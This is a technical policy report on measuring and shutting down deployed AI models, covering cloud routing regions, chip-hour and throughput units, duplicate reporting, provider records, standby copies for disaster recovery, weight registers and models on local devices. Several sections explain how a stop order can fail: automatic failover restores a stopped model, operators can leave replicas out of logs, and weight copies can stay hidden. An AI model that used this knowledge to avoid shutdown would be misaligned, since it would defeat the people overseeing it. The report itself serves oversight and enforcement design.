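An inspector could read the log entry for this request in Switzerland but would find no record of it in customer logs in Spain, where the hardware processed it. The entry identifies the Region that processed the request, but not the building, instance or chip. AWS presumably keeps more detailed operating records, which a regulator would have to ask for.

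Microsoft offers a similar choice in its Azure cloud. It may process a request to a global deployment in any Azure region, and a request to a data-zone deployment anywhere in its US or EU zone. A regional deployment keeps the work in the region the customer picked. In May 2026 the EU zone covered nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, and Microsoft may add regions without notice. New models arrive first on global deployments, so the models that interest a regulator most may be the hardest to locate.

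Microsoft may since have loosened even the regional option. Timewell, a Japanese website, quotes what looks like a newer version of Microsoft's text, in which regional deployments may move requests between regions of the same geography. This is weak evidence of Microsoft's current practice, but companies do revise such definitions, and a rule that relied on one company's definition of a region would change whenever the company revised it.

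A national authority cannot reliably judge how much the country's residents use a model from the number of instances running there. Accelerators are easier to assign to a place because they stay in the same building wherever the requests come from.

### Counting a service that doubles by day

The number of replicas can also vary with the time of day. Nixon and colleagues found that the number of instances on one platform followed token volume, and Microsoft warns customers that its available capacity changes throughout the day with demand. Neither source gives a service's hourly replica counts, so the figures here are invented. In the example, a service runs 100 replicas for twelve hours each night and 200 for twelve hours each day, with eight H100s per replica. The table compares it with two other operators. A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour.

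| Operator | Peak accelerators | Average accelerators | Chip-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 replicas by night, 200 by day | 1,600 | 1,200 | 28,800 |
| 150 replicas all the time | 1,200 | 1,200 | 28,800 |
| 1,800 replicas for two hours a night | 14,400 | 1,200 | 28,800 |

All three operators use an average of 1,200 accelerators over 24 hours, or 28,800 chip-hours, which is the same measurement in different units. The operator that runs only at night has a peak twelve times as high as the steady operator's.

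Chip-hours suit a rule about how much computing a company does over a quarter, while the peak suits a rule about how much it can do at once, which Ord thinks is what matters on the day a new model is ready. A threshold of 1,500 accelerators would catch two of the three operators if applied to the peak and none if applied to the average. A reading at a fixed hour would be the easiest to manipulate, since the service whose use doubles has 800 accelerators in use at midnight and 1,600 at noon.

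An authority that adds up customers' peak use will also overcount the accelerators in use if the peaks come at different times. Suppose a cloud provider has 2,400 accelerators and two customers in opposite time zones, each using 1,600 by day and 800 by night. All 2,400 are always in use, but the customers' peaks add up to 3,200. Adding their average use gives the correct total of 2,400.

A quarterly filing that reports total chip-hours and the highest number of accelerators used in any hour would cover both concerns, but it would not help anyone carry out a shutdown order. An engineer who receives that order needs a list of the replicas running at that moment. If 200 are running at noon, a list from the night before might include only half of them.

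### Units that cloud companies already sell

Cloud companies sell inference capacity by the unit, and a regulator might hope to borrow one. Microsoft's is the provisioned throughput unit (PTU). A customer who buys PTUs gets a fixed amount of processing capacity, which Microsoft holds for that customer whether or not any requests arrive, and pays for it by the hour. Microsoft publishes the formula for working out how many a service needs:

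PTUs = (uncached input tokens per minute + weight × output tokens per minute) ÷ input tokens per minute that one PTU supports

Input counts as zero if it is cached, meaning the service can reuse earlier processing of it. In Microsoft's example, a customer sends 1,000 requests a minute to OpenAI's gpt-5.2, each with 200 tokens of input and 20 of output. Each output token counts as 8 input tokens, and one PTU supports 3,400 input tokens a minute. The customer therefore needs (200,000 + 8 × 20,000) ÷ 3,400, or 105.9 PTUs, which rounds up to 110 because Microsoft sells these PTUs in steps of five. If half of the input is cached, the customer needs 80.

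Of the five working criteria for a unit, the PTU does best on counting, because the number is on an invoice that both parties have a reason to check. But it is a poor measure of hardware. One PTU supports 59,400 input tokens a minute with the small model gpt-4.1-nano and 200 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, almost 300 times fewer. Larger models need more hardware per token, but Microsoft publishes no conversion from PTUs to chips, and for most recent OpenAI models it sets the weight of output tokens to match their price. A price change could therefore alter the number of PTUs without any change in the hardware. Two releases of DeepSeek's V3 in different parts of Microsoft's catalogue also differ by nearly a factor of two, at 4,000 and 2,100 input tokens a minute.

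A customer can buy much less capacity than a whole instance provides. The minimum purchase for gpt-5.2 on a global deployment is 15 PTUs, enough for about 106 output tokens a second if there is no uncached input. DeepSeek's decode servers each generated about 14,800 output tokens a second. The models differ, but a customer with 15 PTUs is probably sharing an instance with other customers.

PTUs also leave out a lot of usage, because they cover only capacity that Microsoft has reserved for particular customers and not pay-per-token traffic. For the OpenAI models, customers can switch on "spillover", which sends requests beyond their reserved capacity to a pay-per-token deployment. If an authority ordered Microsoft to halve one customer's PTUs, spillover could handle the excess requests and the customer might notice little difference.

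Other companies' units are no more general:

- AWS sells "model units", each of which delivers a certain number of input and output tokens per minute for a given model. AWS's *Increase model invocation capacity with Provisioned Throughput in Amazon Bedrock* tells customers to ask their account manager what a unit specifies. AWS also sells reserved capacity directly by tokens, according to AWS's *Purchase a Provisioned Throughput for an Amazon Bedrock model*.
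- Google's "generative AI scale unit" supports 675 tokens a second with the Gemini 3.8 Flash model. Google Cloud's *Calculate Provisioned Throughput requirements* gives output tokens a weight of 5 for that model and cached text a weight of 0.1, and ties each purchase to one project, region, model and version.
- Together AI, another provider, also calls its unit a PTU, but sets its own price and conversion rates.

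The weights alone can change the result. Microsoft's example with half the input cached comes to 260,000 weighted tokens a minute under the gpt-5.2 rules. With Google's weights for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same traffic comes to 210,000.

No authority could add these units up into a national total, but a throughput unit could help define an order to throttle one model at one provider. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to a system's "inference rate" without defining it. An engineer could carry out an instruction such as "no more than 50 PTUs of this model, with spillover off", and an auditor could check it.

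### The same chips in three reports, or in none

Several companies could report the same accelerator. Suppose the developer of the service that doubles by day rents its 1,600 accelerators from a cloud provider, which owns the chips but leases the hall from a data-centre company. Suppose also that a rule requires every company to report the AI computing it operates. The developer operates the replicas, the cloud provider operates the servers and the data-centre company operates the building. If all three report, the authority counts 4,800 accelerators.

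If the rule instead covers companies that both own accelerators and use them to run AI models, the authority counts no replicas. The developer owns no accelerators, the cloud provider can argue that its customer runs the models, and the data-centre company neither owns accelerators nor runs models. Each company has a defensible reading of the rule under which it has nothing to report.

The revoked US executive order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. A cloud provider clearly possesses its machines, but a developer with exclusive use of them for three years could argue either that the order covered it or that it didn't.

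Real arrangements can involve more companies. Microsoft lists V4-Pro under the heading "Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry". DeepSeek made that model, Fireworks is a separate inference company, and Microsoft sells access. If each company had to report "your instances" on a form, they could count the same instance twice or miss it entirely.

A rule could avoid both errors by requiring each fact from the company best placed to know it. The chips' owner would report their number, type, location and chip-hours. The developer, or whoever runs the serving software, would report which models ran on them and in how many instances, with the owner's reference number for the machines. The data-centre company would report its tenants and their power use. The authority would count accelerators only from the owners' filings and check the other filings for contradictions. Overlap matters much less for a shutdown,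 because an authority can order both the developer and the cloud provider to stop the same machines.

### Cloud providers as record-keepers

Lennart Heim and co-authors have proposed that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. In Ansari's summary, providers would serve as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) lists inference computing among the inputs regulators could monitor as developers rely less on scaling up pretraining.

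Providers already have much of the necessary data. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they record the types of accelerator each customer uses, along with chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth, for uses such as billing and fraud detection. Egan and Heim suggest that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when it reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

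In the invented example, the cloud provider could confirm 28,800 chip-hours a day from its own records. If the developer had reported half that, the authority would know that one of the two figures was wrong. The provider could not confirm the number of replicas as easily, because an average of 1,200 accelerators could be running 150 replicas on eight each, 75 on sixteen each, or a training run. Classifiers that use signals such as power and memory traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

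For a model such as Claude, customers also don't provide a check on the reported number of replicas. Those who use Claude on Bedrock pay for tokens or reserved capacity, and they complain when the bill is wrong. The bill doesn't show the number of replicas, so they have no reason to notice when the reported number is false.

Customers' own logs are a limited substitute for the provider's records. AWS shows customers the past 90 days of activity by default, and they can choose to keep it longer. If a customer had kept the default, an authority that asked at the end of April about the first quarter would find most of January missing.

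The proposal has two larger gaps. First, each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing, so a developer that splits its service between two clouds looks smaller to both. Amazon could vouch for the Claude instances in its own data centres but not for those in Google's. No cloud provider has records of the accelerators on a company's own premises. Second, some providers are also developers. When Google serves its Gemini models on its own TPUs in its own data centres, there is no intermediary, so Google would be verifying itself.

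### Ansari's two sets of ratings

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, and Ansari's study of inference, from September, each rate twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement. Both use the same four grades, from highest to lowest: "currently deployable", "near-term" (roughly two to three years in the inference study), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) and "speculative". Where sources disagree about a mechanism, Ansari takes the more cautious view.

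These are the mechanisms closest to the problem of counting:

| Mechanism | Study | Rating | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud metadata and billing records | Hardware | Currently deployable | Chip types and chip-hours at one provider |
| Metering built into chips | Hardware | Requires R&D | Operations done by each chip |
| Token accounting | Inference | Currently deployable | The amount of text each request used |
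| Monitoring across data centres | Inference | Currently deployable | The region that served a request |
| Attested inference | Inference | Near-term | Proof, from a protected area of the chip, of which model gave an answer |
| Certificates for each output | Inference | Requires R&D | A hardware-backed record of the work behind one answer |

None of the twenty inference mechanisms counts instances. The closest measure to a hardware count comes from billing records, which are in the other study.

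Fifteen of the twenty inference mechanisms have the study's top rating, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. It does not mean that anyone has built the complete mechanism or that it would withstand cheating. Ansari notes that data centre monitoring, for example, records where a provider admits and routes a request, not which hardware did the work. For other companies' models on Vertex AI, Google supports request and response logging only on regional endpoints, so a customer who chooses global routing loses the log where it would be most useful.

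The ratings are based mostly on company documentation from May 2026. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely and AWS more briefly, and left out Microsoft's OpenAI service because it would largely repeat the OpenAI findings.

A second person scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, giving the same score as Ansari on five and a score one step stricter on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that the figure depends on the weighting and the small sample. The two disputed mechanisms, signed records of an agent's tool calls and inspection of a model's written reasoning, both have the top rating in the published table. The stricter scores would reduce the number of top-rated mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen.

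Ansari then considers twelve kinds of adversary by combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. Token accounting is adequate against three of the twelve, partly adequate against one and inadequate against two, and it does not apply to the other six. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The high count of deployable mechanisms applies to a deployer that cooperates and to users of low or medium capability.

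### The privacy objection

Bernabei and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, warn that compute governance faces serious privacy obstacles even where the technology works. Ansari thinks these obstacles are greater for inference than for training, because records of individual queries can reveal what people ask.

How strong the objection is depends on what the authority collects. A filing of chip-hours and accelerator types need not include prompts or users' names, and Egan and Heim designed their running total to avoid customer data. Identity checks and request logs are much more intrusive. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. A duty to keep every request would remove that option.

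Privacy protections can make faults harder to investigate, as Anthropic found with its own bugs. The company limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, and it reported that this kept them from examining the bad answers they needed to find the bugs. Outside inspectors under the same limits could still count servers, but they would have more trouble finding out what a particular group of replicas had been doing, which an authority would want to know after an incident.

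### Operators who do not cooperate

The documentation comes from companies that sell to the public. They measure usage because they have to bill for it, and they publish their regions and limits because customers ask. An operator that runs a model only for itself has no customers to bill and no reason to publish anything. Such an operator could be a state agency or criminal group with its own servers, or a laboratory that deploys a model internally.

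Even for cooperative companies, the documents describe only what the systems are supposed to record. The provider's own software fills in the field naming the Region where AWS processed a request. A customer could perhaps test that field by measuring the delay, but AWS puts the typical network delay from Zurich at 27 milliseconds for both Stockholm and Ireland, and at 29 for Spain. A model usually takes seconds to answer, which would mask such small differences. A provider that wanted to hide 50 replicas could leave them out of its logs, and no customer would see anything unusual.

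Metering inside the chip would make this harder, because the count would not depend on the operator's software. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed designs against a determined cheat. A tamper-resistant version would still count operations rather than instances, and Aarne and colleagues estimate that the leading chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that it would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

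Until then, an inspector who cannot trust the logs has to rely on external signs, such as a site's electricity use and heat output. These can reveal a large group of working machines, but they cannot distinguish AI from a climate simulation without other evidence, or show how many copies of a model the machines hold.

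## Stored and standby copies kept for disaster recovery

Operators prepare for disaster recovery by keeping stored files of model weights, idle servers and sometimes whole duplicate sites, so that a fire or a regional power failure does not end the service. A file of weights gives off no heat and needs hardly any electricity, so an inspector looking for external signs of computing will not find it. A count of hardware includes some of these copies and misses others, but any of them can be used to restore a model that an authority has ordered a company to stop.

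### Four levels of readiness

An operator chooses how ready to be by setting a recovery time objective, which Ohio State University's *Disaster Recovery tiers* describes as how long an organisation can go without a specific application. A second target limits how much recent data the organisation may lose. This matters a great deal for a bank's ledger but very little for model weights, because a finished version's weights don't change and a month-old backup is as good as a new one.

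AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* describes four levels:

- Backup and restore: the operator saves the data and configuration, often in another region, and sets up servers only after a disaster.
- Pilot light: the data, the configuration and the servers are already in the recovery region, but the servers are off. Nothing there can answer a request until someone switches them on.
- Warm standby: a smaller version of the service runs in the recovery region all the time and can take over at once, at reduced capacity.
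- Multi-site: a full-size version runs in each region. In the "active/active" form, every region serves users. In the "hot standby" form, one region serves everyone and the others wait.

The recovery times below come from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*. The last two columns show each level for the invented firm, whose three replicas occupy eight accelerators each, assuming its warm standby is a single replica.

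| Level | Recovery time | Loaded instances in the recovery region | Accelerators in use there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Less than 24 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot light | Tens of minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Warm standby | Minutes | 1 | 8 |
| Multi-site | Zero or near zero | 3 | 24 |

With a hot standby, the firm would have six instances on 48 accelerators, but three of those instances would serve no users. Under a rule that counted only hardware serving users, the firm would report 24 accelerators. For a reporting rule about what a company could do, 48 is the better figure, because the firm could switch the standby instances to other work at any time.

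The pilot light is the difficult case to count. If the firm owns the switched-off servers, a count of owned chips includes them, but if it rents, there may be nothing to count. AWS lets customers hibernate virtual machines and pay only for storage, so its billing records would show no chip-hours for those machines while they hibernate. AWS also advises customers to check that their quota in the recovery region (the most they may rent there) is large enough for full production. An authority would learn more from that quota than from the bill about how much a customer could start at short notice.

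A warm standby for a large model can't shrink to one small server, as it can for an ordinary web application, because even an idle instance has to hold all the weights. The smallest practical warm standby for DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about eight H200s, however many users the operator expects.

A rule that borrowed these terms would have to define them. *DR Key Concepts Definitions*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a warm site as partially equipped space that needs more staff, equipment or software before it becomes active. An older planning table from the Missouri Office of Administration also describes a warm site as having only part of the hardware. AWS's warm standby, by contrast, is already running. An exemption for "warm" sites could therefore cover a partially equipped room at one company and a running model at another.

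### How long a stored copy takes to start

AWS's recovery times are for ordinary applications with databases, and large models can take longer. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a deployment guide for an earlier release of the model described above, divides startup into two stages. The operator first downloads about 865 GB of weights, which takes 1.5 to 3 hours. The software then loads the weights across eight GPUs and prepares the sequences of operations it will reuse, for which the guide allows up to about 90 minutes on a first launch. Startup could therefore take up to about four and a half hours, or about 90 minutes if the weights are already on site.

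The 90 minutes is an allowance. NVIDIA's loading times for the newer release are shorter on H200s (under 20 minutes) and longer on GB200s (several hours). The download time depends mostly on the network, since downloading 865 GB in 1.5 to 3 hours requires only 0.6 to 1.3 Gbit/s. A 100 Gbit/s link could transfer the same file in little more than a minute if the storage could keep up.

A pilot light for V4-Pro could thus recover within AWS's "tens of minutes" on H200s, but probably not on GB200s. To recover within minutes, an operator has to keep the weights loaded, which makes the standby an instance.

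The stored file must also be in a format that suits the chips. NVIDIA's guide uses one version of the weights for B200s and another for H200s. The storage in its setup holds only one version, and the servers work offline, so an operator who downloaded the wrong one could not start the model until someone replaced it. To estimate how soon a company could restart a model, an authority would need to know where the files are, what format they are in and which accelerators are near them.

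### A stop order that reaches one region

Suppose the invented firm keeps a warm standby of one replica in a second region, with one of its two stored backups there and the other in a third region. An authority orders it to stop the three replicas in the first region, and an engineer does exactly that. What happens next needs no decision by anyone at the firm:

1. The first region stops responding to health checks, the automatic tests that tell routing software whether a site works. AWS's routing services can then send users only to sites that pass.
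2. The next messages in the 600 open conversations go to the second region. The standby replica answers them, slowly, because it now has the work of three.
3. The scaling software detects the load and starts two more replicas from the file stored in that region. Depending on the chips and the network, the service could be back at full size within ten minutes or within hours.

If the authority then has the second region stopped too, the third still holds a file. AWS's backup service does not restore files automatically, but a customer can write a script to automate this.

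An effective shutdown order would have to start with the control plane. The engineer would turn off failover, automatic scaling and any restore scripts, and only then stop the replicas in every region. Stopping the replicas first triggers the recovery that the order is meant to prevent.

Access to the control plane is still not enough to shut down every standby. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) explains that the more of a standby is already running, the less its recovery relies on the control plane. Blocking new replicas would keep a stored backup or a pilot light from taking over, but a hot standby already has all its replicas loaded and only needs traffic, so an engineer has to stop it directly.

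Good security practice makes it harder to shut down every copy. AWS recommends a separate account for each region, so that an attacker with stolen credentials for one cannot damage the other. As a result, an engineer with full authority over the first region may have none over the second. When a customer deletes a file from AWS's main storage service, a replica in another region stays in place by default, and if the customer has turned on versioning, the service also keeps the original. These features protect against malicious deletion, but they are equally effective against a lawful deletion order carried out in one place.

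AWS has a tool that creates, changes or deletes a deployment across many accounts and regions in a single operation. A firm that built its standbys with this tool could remove them all at once, except for any missing from the tool's records, such as one an engineer had set up by hand.

### Redundancy, shutdown and evidence

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. Under the Act, a system may therefore either keep running or stop when a fault occurs, and nobody is required to keep a second copy of the same model. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as some medical software. Article 55 sets out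 the cybersecurity duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

The legal conflict is therefore milder than the engineering one. If a hospital's software depends on a model under a stop order, the provider could meet its duty of resilience by switching to a different model or handing the work back to staff. The conflict arises because the cheapest backup is usually another copy of the same model, which needs no separate testing. A shutdown rule could resolve this by prohibiting failover to any copy of the stopped model and requiring operators of critical services to keep an alternative ready.

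Investigators add a third demand, that the weights be preserved, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to do this. The company would then have to keep a file that could restart the model. One copy is enough as evidence, since all copies of a version in the same format are identical. But the weights may not be enough to explain a fault. Nobody could have found Anthropic's compiler bug in the weights, for example. Investigators would also need the serving software and its settings, and they would probably need to run the model. A ban on restarts would therefore need an exception for isolated tests.

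A company can keep a copy of a model's weights and still make it impossible to load. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI has companies encrypt stored weights, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents without power. A company under a stop order could withdraw the keys from everyone except a custodian, which would preserve the stored copies as evidence and prevent any standby from loading them. Engineers would still have to unload any standby that was already running, because its weights would be decrypted in memory.

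The arrangement works only if access to the keys is well controlled. RAND (2024), a US research organisation's report on protecting model weights, recommends requiring several people to approve sensitive access. Its highest security level would keep all weights that are not in production on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. A later RAND proposal, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, claims that companies could build isolated facilities with proven technology, but concedes that limited connectivity and fixed software would restrict their use. Such facilities would suit storing and testing a stopped model better than running a public chat service.

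### Registers of weight copies

An engineer carrying out a stop order needs to know where every copy of a model is, but a hardware count leaves out stored copies. A register of weight copies could fill this gap. The closest current rule is in the same *Code of Practice*, which commits companies to keeping an internal registry of all devices and locations where they store model weights that the public cannot download. The code also requires alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

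The registry exists to prevent theft, a narrower purpose than a shutdown register would have, and the company keeps it for itself. It applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The code is also voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary too. According to ADMIN Magazine's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Securing AI*, its principles include tracking assets and disposing of models properly.

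RAND makes a security case for knowing where copies are kept. Its researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and set out five levels of protection. At the second level, they consider it critical to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. The specialists largely agreed on that level's requirements. RAND also warns that one extra, less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough security.

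Disaster recovery works against limiting the number of copies, since each recovery region adds one. The two aims are compatible if "limited" means two or three well-guarded locations. They are much harder to reconcile if every cluster keeps its own file to restart quickly, as in NVIDIA's setup.

A register would have to define what counts as a copy. The hypothetical firm's five copies become eight if each of its three servers also keeps the file on its own disk. The number matters little, because it is almost useless for estimating how much computing the firm does. An engineer needs the register to show each file's location and format, who can decrypt it, and which accelerators could run it. Compressed and fine-tuned versions also need entries, because their files differ from the original and a search for exact matches would miss them.

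Such a register would be cheap and useful for a company that cooperates. The signatories of the EU code have already committed to keeping the main part of it. It would help prevent the company from overlooking a backup, which is a likely way for a good-faith shutdown to fail. An auditor could test the register by picking a storage system at random and checking whether its files match the entries.

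A register would help much less with copies that other people hold. When a customer runs a licensed model on its own servers, the developer may know about that copy but not how many backups the customer has made. The developer could require customers by contract to report their backups, but would have to rely on their honesty. For a model with published weights, a register is pointless, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public.

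Undeclared copies are even harder to control. An inspector can search a hall for accelerators, but an 865 GB copy fits on one ordinary hard disk that can be hidden in a drawer. RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, since a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. This helps a company guard against theft from its own network, but not an authority that suspects the company itself, because the company controls the network and its logs.

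Thieves also do not register their copies. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. A thief still needs accelerators to run the model, so a hardware count could help, but only if its threshold is low enough. Even MIRI's limits would not cover a stolen model the size of V4-Pro running on eight H200s in an otherwise empty building.

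## Models on personal devices and small local servers

A phone or laptop can run a small model by itself, and a business can run a larger one on a server in its own building. Both are forms of edge deployment. The lowest limit in the reporting proposals, MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents, is far above the capacity of a laptop. An authority's ability to learn about a local model or stop it depends mainly on how the model reached the device.

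### Built-in, downloaded and licensed models

Suppose a laptop maker builds a model with 4 billion parameters into its operating system. The maker can record how many devices received the model through its update servers, but not how many are running it unless the devices send usage data. The maker can also disable the model with an update, but laptops that are switched off or have updates turned off will keep a working copy. All of these laptops fall below a hardware threshold, but a regulator has to deal with only one company.

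No company can count or stop all the running copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The website that hosts the file can count downloads, but one person may download a model and never run it, while another copies it to fifty machines. Existing copies still work after the website removes the file, and only the people running them can stop them. Safeguards trained into the model are a weak substitute for shutdown because, as Ansari points out, anyone with the weights can remove them by further training. A hardware threshold covers the few who run the model on a large scale, such as a company with 24 H100s.

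A business may instead license a model and run it on its own server. The developer knows from the contract that the copy exists, but only the customer knows whether it is running. The developer can stop it remotely if the software has to renew its licence online. This does not work if the customer keeps the server offline for security, so an authority would have to order the customer to stop the model. Many customers may be unprepared to do so. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey covered agents in general, not only those on local servers.

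Whether a threshold applies to a licensed model depends on the customer's hardware. One server with eight H200s can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro and still stay below both of MIRI's limits.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". That is accurate for downloaded models but too pessimistic for built-in ones, because a vendor can send the same update to every device without knowing where the devices are.

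### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card perform as well as the world's best models did 6 to 12 months earlier. The best such card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Epoch worked out the largest model that would fit on the leading card of each period, found the highest-scoring open models below that size, and fitted a trend line to their scores. It then measured how far this line trailed the trend line for the world's best models.

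The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over 7 months on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. In July 2025, for instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on a set of very hard science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The 12-month lag in user votes is consistent with that. The data also end in August 2025. In a newer Epoch AI comparison, covering January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, or six on a stricter test. But that comparison includes open models of any size, and one as large as V4-Pro needs a server. It therefore measures how soon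 comparable weights become public rather than how soon comparable models can run on a desktop computer.

Two studies using other methods also find rapid progress. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used public test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year. The paper dates from January 2026, but the leaderboard it used closed in February 2025 and had a highest score of only 52 per cent, so the finding applies to modest abilities and an earlier year.

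In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. The share of questions that local models could handle rose from 23.2 per cent in 2023 to 71.3 per cent in 2025. For ordinary chat questions, "handle" meant that an AI judge rated the local answer at least as good as one from a much larger model. The larger model was open-weight, not one of the leading closed models. Most of the questions needed only one reply, so the share would probably be lower for the long tasks people give to agents, where one early mistake can ruin the result.

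### Which models fit

Epoch AI uses the same kind of memory formula as for servers. It allows 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4-bit compression, plus about 9 GB in total for the cache and working space. The table applies these allowances to three open models, though actual cache sizes vary by model.

| Model | Weights | Total | Smallest of these machines that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 14.6 GB | 24 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |
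| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 16.7 GB | 26 GB | One RTX 5090 with 32 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B, 120 billion | 65 GB | 74 GB | An Apple M4 Max computer with 128 GB |

The Qwen model only just fits on an RTX 3090. A speaker in an AI Engineer talk runs it on one and considers it better than a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. That is one enthusiast's opinion, but he once ran Llama 2 on the same card, so the improvement since then came entirely from the models and software.

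Saad-Falcon and colleagues confirmed the last row of the table. On average, gpt-oss-120B answered 71.4 per cent of their questions correctly, compared with 49.6 per cent for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

Long answers leave less memory for the model itself. Epoch's memory allowance assumes a context of about 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the cache from under 7 GiB to about 15 GiB. The largest model an RTX 5090 can hold then drops from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

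### Ten thousand laptops

MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Suppose 10,000 laptops, each with a tenth of an H100's capacity, are running small models. Together they have 1,000 H100-equivalents, more than 60 times MIRI's limit, although each laptop has only 1/160 of that limit. The total is just under Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold and about 1 per cent of the threshold in the revoked US executive order.

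The laptops' total capacity is a poor measure of what they are doing. If each owner uses the model for an hour a day, an average of about 417 laptops are running it at any moment, on unrelated tasks. Officials who wanted the total could get it more easily by asking the vendor how many devices have the model and multiplying by the capacity of each.

Laptops in one building are a more awkward case because MIRI's co-location clause adds their chips together. Scher and colleagues define AI chips to include GPUs and NPUs (neural processing units, the small AI circuits in many new phones and laptops). Read literally, the draft would require a school with 161 of these laptops to register as a covered chip cluster.

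Even fewer machines could exceed the memory limit. The M4 Max shares its 128 GB of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor. If all of it counts as accelerator memory, eleven computers with this chip in one office exceed 1,280 GB.

The drafters are unlikely to have intended either result. They could exclude any device below a minimum size, but then someone could fill a hall with gaming cards that each fall just below it. The exclusion would have to end when one owner gathers many devices to work on the same job, so the drafters would again have to define "the same job".

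### When separate devices form one system

MIRI's draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", regardless of where they are located. Three arrangements of laptops in different homes show which cases this phrase can and cannot distinguish.

| What the laptops share | Does the clause apply? | What would stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Only a vendor, which built in the same model | No | An update from the vendor |
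| A task, which a coordinating program divides among them | Probably | Stopping the program, though the models remain |
| One set of weights, with a part on each laptop | Yes | Stopping any laptop whose part nobody else holds |

V4-Pro's weights take up 893 GB, so 112 laptops that could each spare 8 GB would hold one complete set. By the definition used here, they would be a single inference instance, even if they were spread over 112 homes. The instance would be very slow, because each token has to pass through every laptop in turn. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per laptop, each token would take more than two seconds and a 500-token answer about 19 minutes. Someone with a small budget would do better with a smaller model on one good machine, so splitting weights across laptops is an unlikely way to avoid a threshold for now.

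A shared task is more plausible, because the laptops only need to exchange instructions and results. The research agent with 40 sub-agents could run on 40 laptops, each with its own complete model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that people may pool consumer GPUs to develop and run advanced models. The clause covers such a group in principle, but an inspector visiting one home will see an ordinary laptop running an ordinary model. The evidence of a shared task is in the coordinating program and its messages, which may be on a server in another country.

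For an emergency shutdown order, common control matters more than a common workload. If 10,000 laptops share a vendor but never work together, they are not a cluster under a definition based on a common workload, even though that vendor can stop nearly all of them.

The bandwidth condition in the same definition doesn't exclude large groups of laptops if their internet connections count towards the 25 Gbit/s total. Ten thousand laptops would exceed that total with just over 2.5 Mbit/s each, which is slow for a home connection. The drafters chose the figure to leave out ordinary internet connections, so they presumably meant the link to a single machine. The definition should specify this, because otherwise any large group of online devices could qualify.

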